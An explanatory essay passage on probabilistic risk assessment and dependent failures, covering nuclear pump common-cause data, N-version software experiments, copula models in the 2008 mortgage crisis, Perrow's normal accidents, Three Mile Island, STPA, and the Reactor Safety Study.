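*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the latest full set of estimates, covering 2006 to 2020. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start, the database holds four common-cause events and about 340 independent ones. Ma and Kvarfordt combine these counts with a starting estimate from industry-wide data and put $\alpha_2$ at 1.1%. An event in which both pumps fail counts as two pump failures, so about 2.1% of a pump's failures come from a cause that also makes the other pump fail. This is roughly a fifth of the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in the example. The IAEA guidance suggests that value for a first pass and describes it as "presumably conservative".

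The table applies the models to pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands. It shows how many times in a million demands all the pumps would fail together.

| Number of pumps | Independence | Beta factor of 0.1 | Alpha factors from US data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 101 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 100 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 100 | 8 |

On the US figures, a third pump cuts the risk by about a third. That is a much larger reduction than the beta-factor model implies, but far smaller than the 1,000-fold reduction expected if the pumps failed independently. The exact benefit is uncertain because four events provide little information about groups of three or four pumps. Even for two pumps, the 90% range for $\alpha_2$ runs from 0.17% to 2.6%.

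Pump failures are also less likely to be shared than failures of some other equipment. Ma and Kvarfordt estimate $\alpha_2$ at 3.7% for the motor-driven pumps of one backup cooling system, and at 15% for clogging in extreme conditions of the screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intakes. A storm that sends weed or debris towards one screen is likely to send it towards the next.

The chance that components fail together depends on the cause of the failure as well as the type of component. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report a version of the model that estimates separate factors for different causes. For pumps that fail to start, the chance that a failure event disables both is 3.5% for environmental causes, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for design faults. An engineer who finds that dirt stopped one pump therefore has more reason to suspect the other than the overall average of 1.1% suggests.

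Recorded common-cause events of all kinds in US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline may mean that plants have become safer, but it leaves less evidence about how dependent their components are. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make and think a new method may be necessary.

The definition of a common-cause event limits what these figures cover. The database leaves out failures caused by equipment outside a component's boundary, which the model is supposed to represent separately. A fire that destroys the cables to two working pumps would therefore probably not raise $\alpha_2$ for pumps, and an analyst who uses the right alpha factors can still leave out a fire like the one at Browns Ferry. The figures also describe single reactors, so they do not measure the chance that one event disables several at once, as the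 tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

Corrections of this kind are less routine elsewhere. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson criticises the severity-and-likelihood grids common in defence projects. In her experience, which she calls anecdotal, analysts who fill in these grids usually rate failures one at a time and assume they are independent. The critique's third premise seems to fit this practice better than it fits reactor PRA.

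### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The pump figures describe machines that wear out, clog and break. Software does none of these things, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. If one copy fails on an input, a backup copy will normally fail on it too, so $\beta$ is close to 1. For this reason Leveson thinks redundancy is "not useful for software".

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way round the problem. Separate teams write different programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. The case for very high reliability rested on the hope that separate teams would make different mistakes, so their programs would fail independently.

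John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, without working together. Each program processed simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They ran all 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

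Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The counts imply that if a program picked at random failed on an input, a second program picked at random had about a 2% chance of failing on it too, nearly thirty times the average failure rate.

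In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the mistakes that caused the failures. Some programmers had made the same logical error. For instance, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer because computers store numbers with limited precision. Other programs had mistakes with little in common but failed together because the same inputs happened to expose them.

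The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the method. They objected that the problem was small, that the programmers were students, and that the development process was less rigorous than they recommended. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the Los Angeles group had used students too. They also said critics had exaggerated their claim, since they had rejected the assumption of independence for one set of programs and had not shown that multiple versions are useless.

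Better programmers or stricter procedures might well produce fewer shared mistakes, and the experiment's million random radar readings were not a sample of real attacks. But multiplying failure rates requires evidence that the failures are independent, and the experiment made it unreasonable to assume independence merely because the teams worked separately. The data also give some support for using several versions. Les Hatton used them in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) to compare single programs with groups of three that vote. On average, voting reduced the failure rate by a factor in the tens, compared with the hundreds expected if failures were independent.

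### Some inputs are harder than others

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained why programs written separately do not fail independently, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). For a program picked at random from all those that programmers might have written, the probability $\theta(x)$ of failing on input $x$ measures how difficult that input is.

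Take one input and two programs whose authors worked separately. The chance that both fail on it is $\theta(x) \times \theta(x)$, because the failures are conditionally independent given the input. A user does not know in advance which input will come up, so the overall chance is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

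$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So on average, two programs from the same pool of programmers fail together at least as often as independence implies, even if the programmers never communicate.

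Suppose two programs each have a failure probability of 0.01 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest. Each program's average is 0.001, so assuming independence gives a joint failure probability of 0.000001. The true probability is $0.1 \times 0.01^2 = 0.00001$, ten times as high. If the difficulty were concentrated in one input out of a thousand, on which every program failed, the average would still be 0.001, but the second program would add no protection. Testing each program separately could not distinguish these cases from an even spread of difficulty, because the failure rate is the same in all of them. The errors of different language models are correlated for a similar reason.

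Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller found a possible way out in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They let the two programs come from different methods of development, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

A covariance can be negative, in which case joint failures are rarer than under independence. Suppose each method has trouble with a tenth of inputs, as before. If both have trouble with the same tenth, joint failures are ten times as common as under independence. If only one input in a hundred is hard for both, joint failures are as common as under independence. If no input is hard for both, the programs never fail together.

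Engineers can try to bring this about by requiring different algorithms, programming languages or sensors. It is hard to show that they have succeeded, because nobody can observe $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ directly. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a million runs, an engineer would need about three million runs without a joint failure. Engineers therefore need to assume independence only when they have too few tests to provide much evidence for it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) about aircraft software, for which the target is often one failure in a billion hours (over 100,000 years).

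Physical equipment has a milder version of the same problem. The IAEA guidance generally treats fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, but warns about components that look different but contain identical parts.

### Can a backup add danger?

In all these models, a backup may fail to help but cannot do harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), on the security of nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He describes three ways extra protection can backfire. It can introduce new failures that disable the rest of the system, lead people to leave the work to one another, and encourage managers to take more risks because they feel safer.

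Adding guards, for example, can create new failures, since any guard might be working for the enemy. If one guard in a thousand is, a site with 20 guards has about a 2% chance of employing at least one traitor, about twice the chance for a site with 10. The extra guards may still be worthwhile if an attack from outside is the greater danger.

The same trade-off applies to machines. Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others, but one failure in a hundred is violent enough to flood the room and stop every pump. With $n$ pumps, where $n$ is at least two, the chance of losing all of them is roughly

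$$0.001^n + n \times 0.001 \times 0.01.$$

One pump alone fails with probability 0.001. Adding a second lowers the risk to 0.000021, nearly fifty times less. Adding a third raises it to 0.00003, because the third pump is another possible source of flooding and there was almost no risk from independent failures left to remove. A backup can therefore increase the danger, although in this example the first one is still well worth adding. A wall between the pumps would also change these figures.

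Sagan's second mechanism makes a system worse only when behaviour changes a lot. If one inspector misses one fault in ten, two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss one in a hundred. If each relaxes because the other is there, the pair does worse than the single inspector only when each misses more than about 32% of faults, over three times as many as before. This may happen in some organisations, but a smaller drop in attention would remove only part of the second inspector's benefit.

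Sagan argues from cases and organisation theory, so he shows that extra protection can make things worse, but not how often it does. The falling number of common-cause events in US reactors suggests that well-monitored organisations can run many backups without a growing number of shared failures. This decline is weaker evidence about security forces, whose opponents look for whatever the defences have in common.

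### Mortgages, and a correlation that was too simple

A risk model can include dependence, as the examples of pumps and programs suggest it should, and still be wrong. The people who rated mortgage securities before 2008 included dependence in their models, and many of their ratings were disastrously wrong.

A bank can pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers, or tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses and the senior tranche the last, so the senior tranche is safe unless many borrowers default together. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applies the same method to bonds or other loans. Many CDOs before 2008 held the riskier tranches of existing mortgage pools, and much of the new debt they issued received the top rating, AAA.

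The value of a senior tranche depends almost entirely on the chance that many loans default at once. Analysts usually estimated this chance with the Gaussian copula, which David X. Li had brought to credit markets in *On Default Correlation* (2000). A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. The simplest Gaussian version is the shared-factor model described earlier for the errors of language models, with both the factor and the noise normally distributed. Here the shared factor $U$ might be the state of the economy, $\rho$ is the correlation between any two loans' scores, and the analyst sets the default threshold to match each loan's individual default probability $p$.

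In a very large pool the loans' separate luck averages out, and the share that defaults depends only on $U$:

$$D(U) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,U}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a bell-curve variable is below $z$. If $p$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.1, about 4% of loans default when $U$ is at its average of zero. When $U$ is three standard deviations below average, 23% default.

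Suppose a senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. The formula gives the following chances.

| Correlation between scores | Each loan has a 5% chance of default | Each loan has a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 15% |

Assuming a correlation of 0.1 is much better than assuming independence, but if the true correlation is 0.3, the risk is over ten times as high as the analyst thinks. If each loan is also twice as likely to default as assumed, the risk is about forty times as high. Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford simulated pools of 100 bonds in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) and found that modest errors in the inputs could give an AAA security a substantial chance of default. The effect was much stronger for securities built from the tranches of other CDOs. The first pooling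 had already averaged out most of the risk specific to individual loans, so the remaining risk came largely from the shared factor, which a second pooling could do little to reduce.

The bell curve brings in a further assumption, about extremes. Tail dependence measures how likely one loan's score is to be extremely low given that another's is. Formally, it is the limit of

$$P(\text{B is in its worst fraction } q \mid \text{A is in its worst fraction } q)$$

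as $q$ shrinks towards zero. For a Gaussian copula the limit is zero at any correlation below 1. An alternative called the Student $t$ copula multiplies all the scores by one shared random number, which is occasionally large and makes them all extreme together. The next table compares the two at a correlation of 0.5, using a $t$ copula with four degrees of freedom, a setting that makes extremes fairly common.

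| A has an outcome this bad | Chance that B does too, Gaussian | Chance that B does too, Student $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 24% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 25% |

Statisticians call the Gaussian pattern asymptotic independence. The term can mislead, because the 5% chance in the third row is still about fifty times the chance under true independence. In practice, the problem is that the models give fairly similar results for everyday bad outcomes, where there are data, but very different results for rare ones, where there are few. US lenders had especially little data on rare outcomes because house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s.

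Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the rating agency Standard & Poor's put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO failing within five years at 0.12%. By the agency's internal figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times as many as predicted. Securities that held mortgages directly did far better. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) examined US securities of this kind that had no government-backed guarantee, and found that those rated AAA had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The worst errors therefore came from the second round of pooling, as the sensitivity results would suggest.

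The Gaussian copula's share of the blame is harder to determine. The first table shows that the copula can produce large modelled risks when its inputs are pessimistic enough, so poor estimates of default rates and correlations could have caused much of the damage even in a model with the right kind of tail. The agencies also departed from their own models. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) and found that a leading agency frequently made the AAA tranche larger than its main model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades.

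## Accidents in which no single part is to blame

An analyst can look for a shared cause, such as a flood or a fall in house prices, but some accidents have none. In these accidents, several small faults with separate origins combine in a way nobody planned for, and the people in charge cannot work out in time what is happening. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these normal accidents, or system accidents, and argued that they will keep happening in some technologies, however well people design and run those technologies.

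### Perrow's theory

The theory rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not intend and its operators cannot readily see or understand. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another, so trouble in one stage can show up elsewhere. A system is tightly coupled if a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others and there is little slack to absorb it. This is a stronger condition than coupling in general, since two pendulums joined by a weak spring are coupled, but not tightly.

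Perrow used the two properties to sort systems into four groups. He called interactions "linear", as opposed to complex, when faults spread in a familiar and visible order. He did not mean "linear" in the mathematical sense.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

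Perrow expected system accidents in systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. No part is perfect, so small faults are always present. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and nobody can study every combination in advance. When a bad combination occurs, operators tend to mistake it for something familiar, and tight coupling leaves them little time to discover the mistake. Safety devices add more parts that can interact. Perrow also thought such systems place contradictory demands on management, because people on the spot need to use their own judgement to handle surprises, while tight coupling requires central control.

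This supports the claim that some accidents will get past every precaution, but does not show how often. If each plant had a one-in-10,000 chance of a system accident each year, a fleet of 100 plants would have one a century on average, and Perrow would still be right that accidents were inevitable. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next five years, or roughly one for every 25 years that a plant operates. This forecast is hard to check because "near accidents" is a loose category. US plants have since run for thousands of reactor-years without another melted core.

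### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case is the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor heated water in a closed primary loop. Steam generators passed the heat to a second loop, where steam drove the turbine.

1. Shortly after 4 a.m., a fault in the equipment that purified the second loop's water stopped the pumps feeding the steam generators. The turbine shut down, as its designers intended.
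2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through. The operators took about eight minutes to notice.
3. With nothing removing its heat, the primary loop's pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Its fuel went on producing heat, as fuel does after a shutdown.
4. The pressure fell and the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.
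5. The reactor was now losing its cooling water. After about two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began to replace it.
6. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. They relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the primary loop. Steam forming in the loop pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the core was losing water. The operators feared that the tank would fill completely and damage the system, and they cut back the emergency pumps.
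7. Over an hour later, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators switched them off. The top of the core was soon out of the water.
8. About two hours and twenty minutes after the start, someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the leak.

About half the core melted, although little radioactive material escaped. Investigators took years to discover how much had melted, and in 1981 Perrow still thought the core had only been damaged.

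Cutting back the pumps was a mistake, but it was a reasonable response to the accident the operators thought they were having. So many alarms were going off that they had to silence some, and the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. Pressure was low in one place and high in another, which an official of Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, called "a mysterious performance".

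### Was it a normal accident?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) argues that it was not, because management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. Perrow's own article contains plenty of evidence for this. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. Their reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the valve before any damage occurred. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox then urged the company to warn other plants. Their memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island operators made the same mistake eighteen months later.

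Perrow replies that warnings are easy to pick out only afterwards. US plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. Some of the company's experts also objected to the memo because they feared that leaving the pumps on would overfill the pressuriser. Even the revised instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant and had to change again. This is a good defence of the people who missed the warning, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nobody could have prevented the accident. A few engineers had understood the danger, and a light showing the valve's actual position would probably have been enough to prevent it.

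In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which ones. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Sammarco notes the same complaint and the lack of criteria for quantifying complexity, and he tries to supply such criteria for computer systems.

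The vagueness matters most in the dispute over high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) described organisations that seemed to run hazardous systems with very few accidents, including US air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. Researchers in this tradition credit a shared commitment to safety, training that lets junior staff act on their own, constant learning from mistakes, and plenty of backups. If they are right, good management can overcome the structural problems Perrow identified.

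In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Yet Perrow's chart puts airways among the tightly coupled systems. If people can reclassify a system as loosely coupled once it turns out to be safe, no safety record can count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

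Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic. His argument that safety measures add complexity applies mainly to backups. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, or loosen the connections between parts. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

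Few people have tested the theory statistically. Frederick Wolf tried to test it directly in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. The relationship was significant at p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong in about 1 in 100 samples. Wolf's interpretation that tight budgets can cause tight coupling is plausible, but "validated" is too strong a word, because the result concerns resources, while Perrow predicted that complexity and coupling are dangerous in combination. Wolf and Sampson reported evidence of that interaction in 2007. However, reportable spills are much more common than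 disasters, and many have a simple cause, such as a leaking pipe.

### When every component works as specified

Perrow's accidents start with failures. Leveson makes the stronger claim that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) distinguishes reliability, the probability that something meets its specification, from safety, the absence of unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other.

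Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was meant to descend on its engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement could produce a brief false signal. This was normal behaviour for the legs. The software's designers had been told that such a signal meant the lander was on the ground, so the software remembered it and, once it was allowed to act on the sensors, shut down the engines. The lander was then about 40 metres up and would have hit the surface at roughly 80 kilometres an hour. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is the investigators' most probable explanation rather than an established fact.)

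More reliable legs or software would not have saved the lander. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a safe system keeps its behaviour within certain constraints, and an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce one of them. Controllers range from software and operators up to managers and regulators. Each acts on a model of the process it controls and uses feedback to update that model. An accident can happen when the model is wrong. The lander's software treated the lander as already on the ground, and the operators at Three Mile Island believed the valve was shut.

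### STPA on a chemical reactor

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for accidents before they happen. Leveson and John Thomas describe four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). A small accident at a British chemical plant, which Leveson takes from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, shows how the steps work. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into the condenser that removed the reaction's heat.

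The analyst begins with the losses to avoid, here injuries and the release of chemicals. The hazard that could lead to them is an overheated reactor, so the safety constraint is that cooling must keep pace with the reaction.

The next step is to diagram the control structure. The computer sends commands to the catalyst and water valves. Sensors around the plant send data back to the computer, which sounds an alarm for the operators if it detects a fault.

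The analyst then goes through each command and asks how it could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Adding catalyst | Raising the water flow |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving it | No hazard, because no reaction starts | The flow stays low after the catalyst goes in |
| Giving it in the wrong conditions | Catalyst goes in when no cooling is available | No hazard from overheating |
| Giving it too early or too late | Catalyst goes in before cooling is ready | The flow rises after the reactor has overheated |
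| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Too much catalyst goes in | The flow stops rising before it is high enough |

The last step is to find scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. The water flow might stop rising because a temperature sensor reads too low, or because the computer is following its requirements. The programmers had been told that, if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to raise the flow. The computer sounded the alarm and held the flow where it was. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through a relief valve.

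The low oil was a fault of sorts, but it had nothing to do with the reaction. The danger came from the rule, which was sensible only while the plant was in a steady state. An engineer who noticed this could replace the rule with one that stops the catalyst feed and increases the cooling.

### What a fault tree can hold

Leveson uses cases like these to argue that PRA has serious limits. Her objections, some stronger than others, concern its treatment of chains of events, software, human decisions and organisational change.

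Leveson argues that modelling accidents as chains of events leads analysts to look for a single line of causes and to stop at an arbitrary point, often where they find someone to blame. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" instead of "ROZO" into the flight computer and so selected the wrong radio beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations, from the pilot's failure to check the entry to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

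A fault tree can show many causes side by side, so an analyst need not choose one. But a missing standard is a condition present on every flight, and a tree usually reflects it only in the probability assigned to an event such as "pilot selects the wrong beacon". That probability can be correct without the diagram showing how to lower it. STPA is better at identifying such conditions, though its users must also decide where to stop when choosing which managers and regulators to include in the control structure.

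Leveson is right that a box labelled "software fails" is close to useless, because software that follows a bad requirement has not failed. But an analyst could add a more specific box, "alarm interrupts the rise in cooling", under "reactor overheats". Suppose the plant runs 1,000 batches a year, the cooling flow takes five minutes to rise in each, and 20 alarms a year occur at random times. The flow is then rising about 1% of the time, and an alarm will interrupt it about 0.19 times a year, or once every five years. The tree can therefore represent an accident in which every component works as specified, provided that someone has noticed the rule. Fault trees do little to help people notice it, because their users mostly look for things that break.

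Leveson says that once analysts know about such a flaw, they should fix it instead of measuring it. That is good advice when the fix is cheap, as it is here, but less useful when a fix costs billions or creates a new danger. It also doesn't help analysts estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

Human decisions cause a similar difficulty. Operators might wrongly cut back the emergency pumps in one emergency out of 1,000. But if a stuck valve produces a misleading gauge reading, and they have been trained to respond to that reading by cutting back the pumps, they may do so nearly every time. A tree can include this as a conditional probability, but estimating that probability is harder, and an analyst who treats operators as parts with a fixed failure rate will get it badly wrong. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks and operator error in 1975, and the US nuclear regulator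 later developed ATHEANA, a method of looking for situations that make such errors likely.

The objection about organisations seems the strongest. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the plant's owners had shut down refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes this as a gradual migration towards danger under pressure to save money. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, independently, and cost-cutting raises both rates to one in ten. The chance of losing both rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The original tree still shows correctly how the accident could happen, but its result is now a hundred times too low. Analysts could use regular inspections to update the inputs, but the organisations that most need to do this may be the least likely to, because updating also costs money. In 1996, Elisabeth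 Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy proposed a way to link management decisions to the inputs of a PRA, but Leveson thinks no such effort has yet been effective.

### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that STPA, their own method, found every scenario that older methods found in all the comparisons they know of. They say it also found many more, often involving software or components that had not failed, and took less time and money. Other researchers' results are more mixed.

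In a controlled experiment published in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse three software-controlled systems, including a train door controller. The students used STPA, fault trees, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and the consequences. STPA covered more of the software's safety requirements than the other methods, but inexperienced analysts needed more time to use it. In a 2019 case study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and concluded that the two gave similar results.

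So STPA probably helps people find problems in software and in how parts interact, where the older methods are weakest. Neither the experiment nor the case study shows that it prevents more accidents. A longer list of scenarios is useful only if it contains dangers that matter and somebody acts on them.

STPA also produces no probabilities. The table for the chemical reactor contains six unsafe commands, and nothing in it shows which to deal with first if money is short. Nor can it show whether a reactor meets a numerical goal, such as less than one damaged core in 10,000 years. Leveson suggests that there may be better ways to express risk than as a probability, but choosing between two expensive safeguards still requires some judgement of how much each would help. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, has developed a procedure called HAZCADS that uses STPA to find unsafe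 commands and then places them in fault trees. This seems a sensible division of labour, and it suggests that the two methods are less opposed than Leveson's criticisms imply. (Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI.)

In *Complexity for complexity*, Ale and Slater (2023) raise a different objection, which applies to the search for more realistic models in general. They argue that as a model gets closer to a real system, it becomes as hard to understand as the system itself. They mainly criticise the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models how everyday variations in people's work can combine. Real systems seldom fail, so a faithful simulation will seldom fail either. If a plant averages one disaster every 10,000 years, analysts must simulate about 10,000 years of operation to expect one, and may then need a simpler model to explain what happened.

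Ale and Slater think the older methods are insufficient, and they warn that fault trees can mislead when safeguards interact. But they doubt that ignorance of complex interactions is the main reason disasters happen. Fires had spread through the cladding of several buildings before the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, had a single point of failure, something engineers have long known to avoid. Ale and Slater chose these examples to make their point, so the examples do not show how common such cases are. In both, however, a simple analysis could have identified the danger, and a more elaborate model would have helped only if it had persuaded someone to act.

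## How reactor and Space Shuttle assessments compared with events

In 1966 General Electric calculated that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that the company assumed each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and multiplied the three probabilities together. Critics of risk assessment usually have this kind of calculation in mind. US officials had given a similar figure in 1957, based on a poll of experts. They admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

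### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full PRA of nuclear plants, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, gave a much higher figure. About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied one reactor of each of the two main US types in detail and followed thousands of accident paths, some beginning with a loss of cooling water and others with a disturbance, such as a power cut, that forces the reactor to shut down. They then estimated deaths and damage for 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive release, weather and population.

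The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was fifty times the 1966 estimate of one in a million, although the two calculations defined an accident slightly differently. Breaking the reactor into parts more carefully raised the estimate, as critics of that method would have expected.

The executive summary was more reassuring than the analysis justified. It compared the risk from 100 reactors to the risk from meteorites, put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, and said the analysts were unlikely to have overlooked any accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

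In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which probably lowered the estimate. It also did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, which raised it. The analysts had extended their results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of the others lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in one reactor the analysts had studied.

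The reviewers disagreed about how much risk unknown scenarios might add. They called a missing scenario significant if it would at least double the total risk, and nobody had found one in the three years since the study came out. Some concluded that unknown scenarios would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

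The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. The Commission still supported wider use of PRA.

Ten weeks later, a small leak and operator error, both of which the study had stressed, destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had not analysed a reactor of that make, so it did not predict the accident in detail. But Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little attention to small leaks and human error. In the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock credits the accident with reviving PRA.

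### What the next study changed

In 1990 the NRC published the final version of a second large study, NUREG-1150, which covered five named plants. The NRC had issued a draft in 1987 and revised it after extensive peer review. The study drew on fifteen years of experience, which had revealed dependencies that analysts understood less well in 1975.

The NRC gives the example of seal failure in the pumps that circulate cooling water. The seals themselves need cooling. If a plant loses all its electrical power, the seals can overheat and leak, and the same power loss disables the emergency pumps that should replace the lost water. Once analysts knew about this link, they could include it in an event tree as a conditional probability.

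The study also calculated the risk from fires and earthquakes at two of the plants. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, fires contributed about four times as much to the chance of core damage as all accidents that began with failures in the plant's own systems. Lewis and colleagues had been right to doubt that such events were negligible.

The results differed greatly between plants. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, report that the average estimates from this study and an earlier German one ranged from one core melt in 250,000 reactor-years to one in about 2,900. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) Zion, in Illinois, accounted for about three-quarters of the combined core-melt frequency estimated for the five US plants. With this much variation, two reactors could not have represented a hundred very well.

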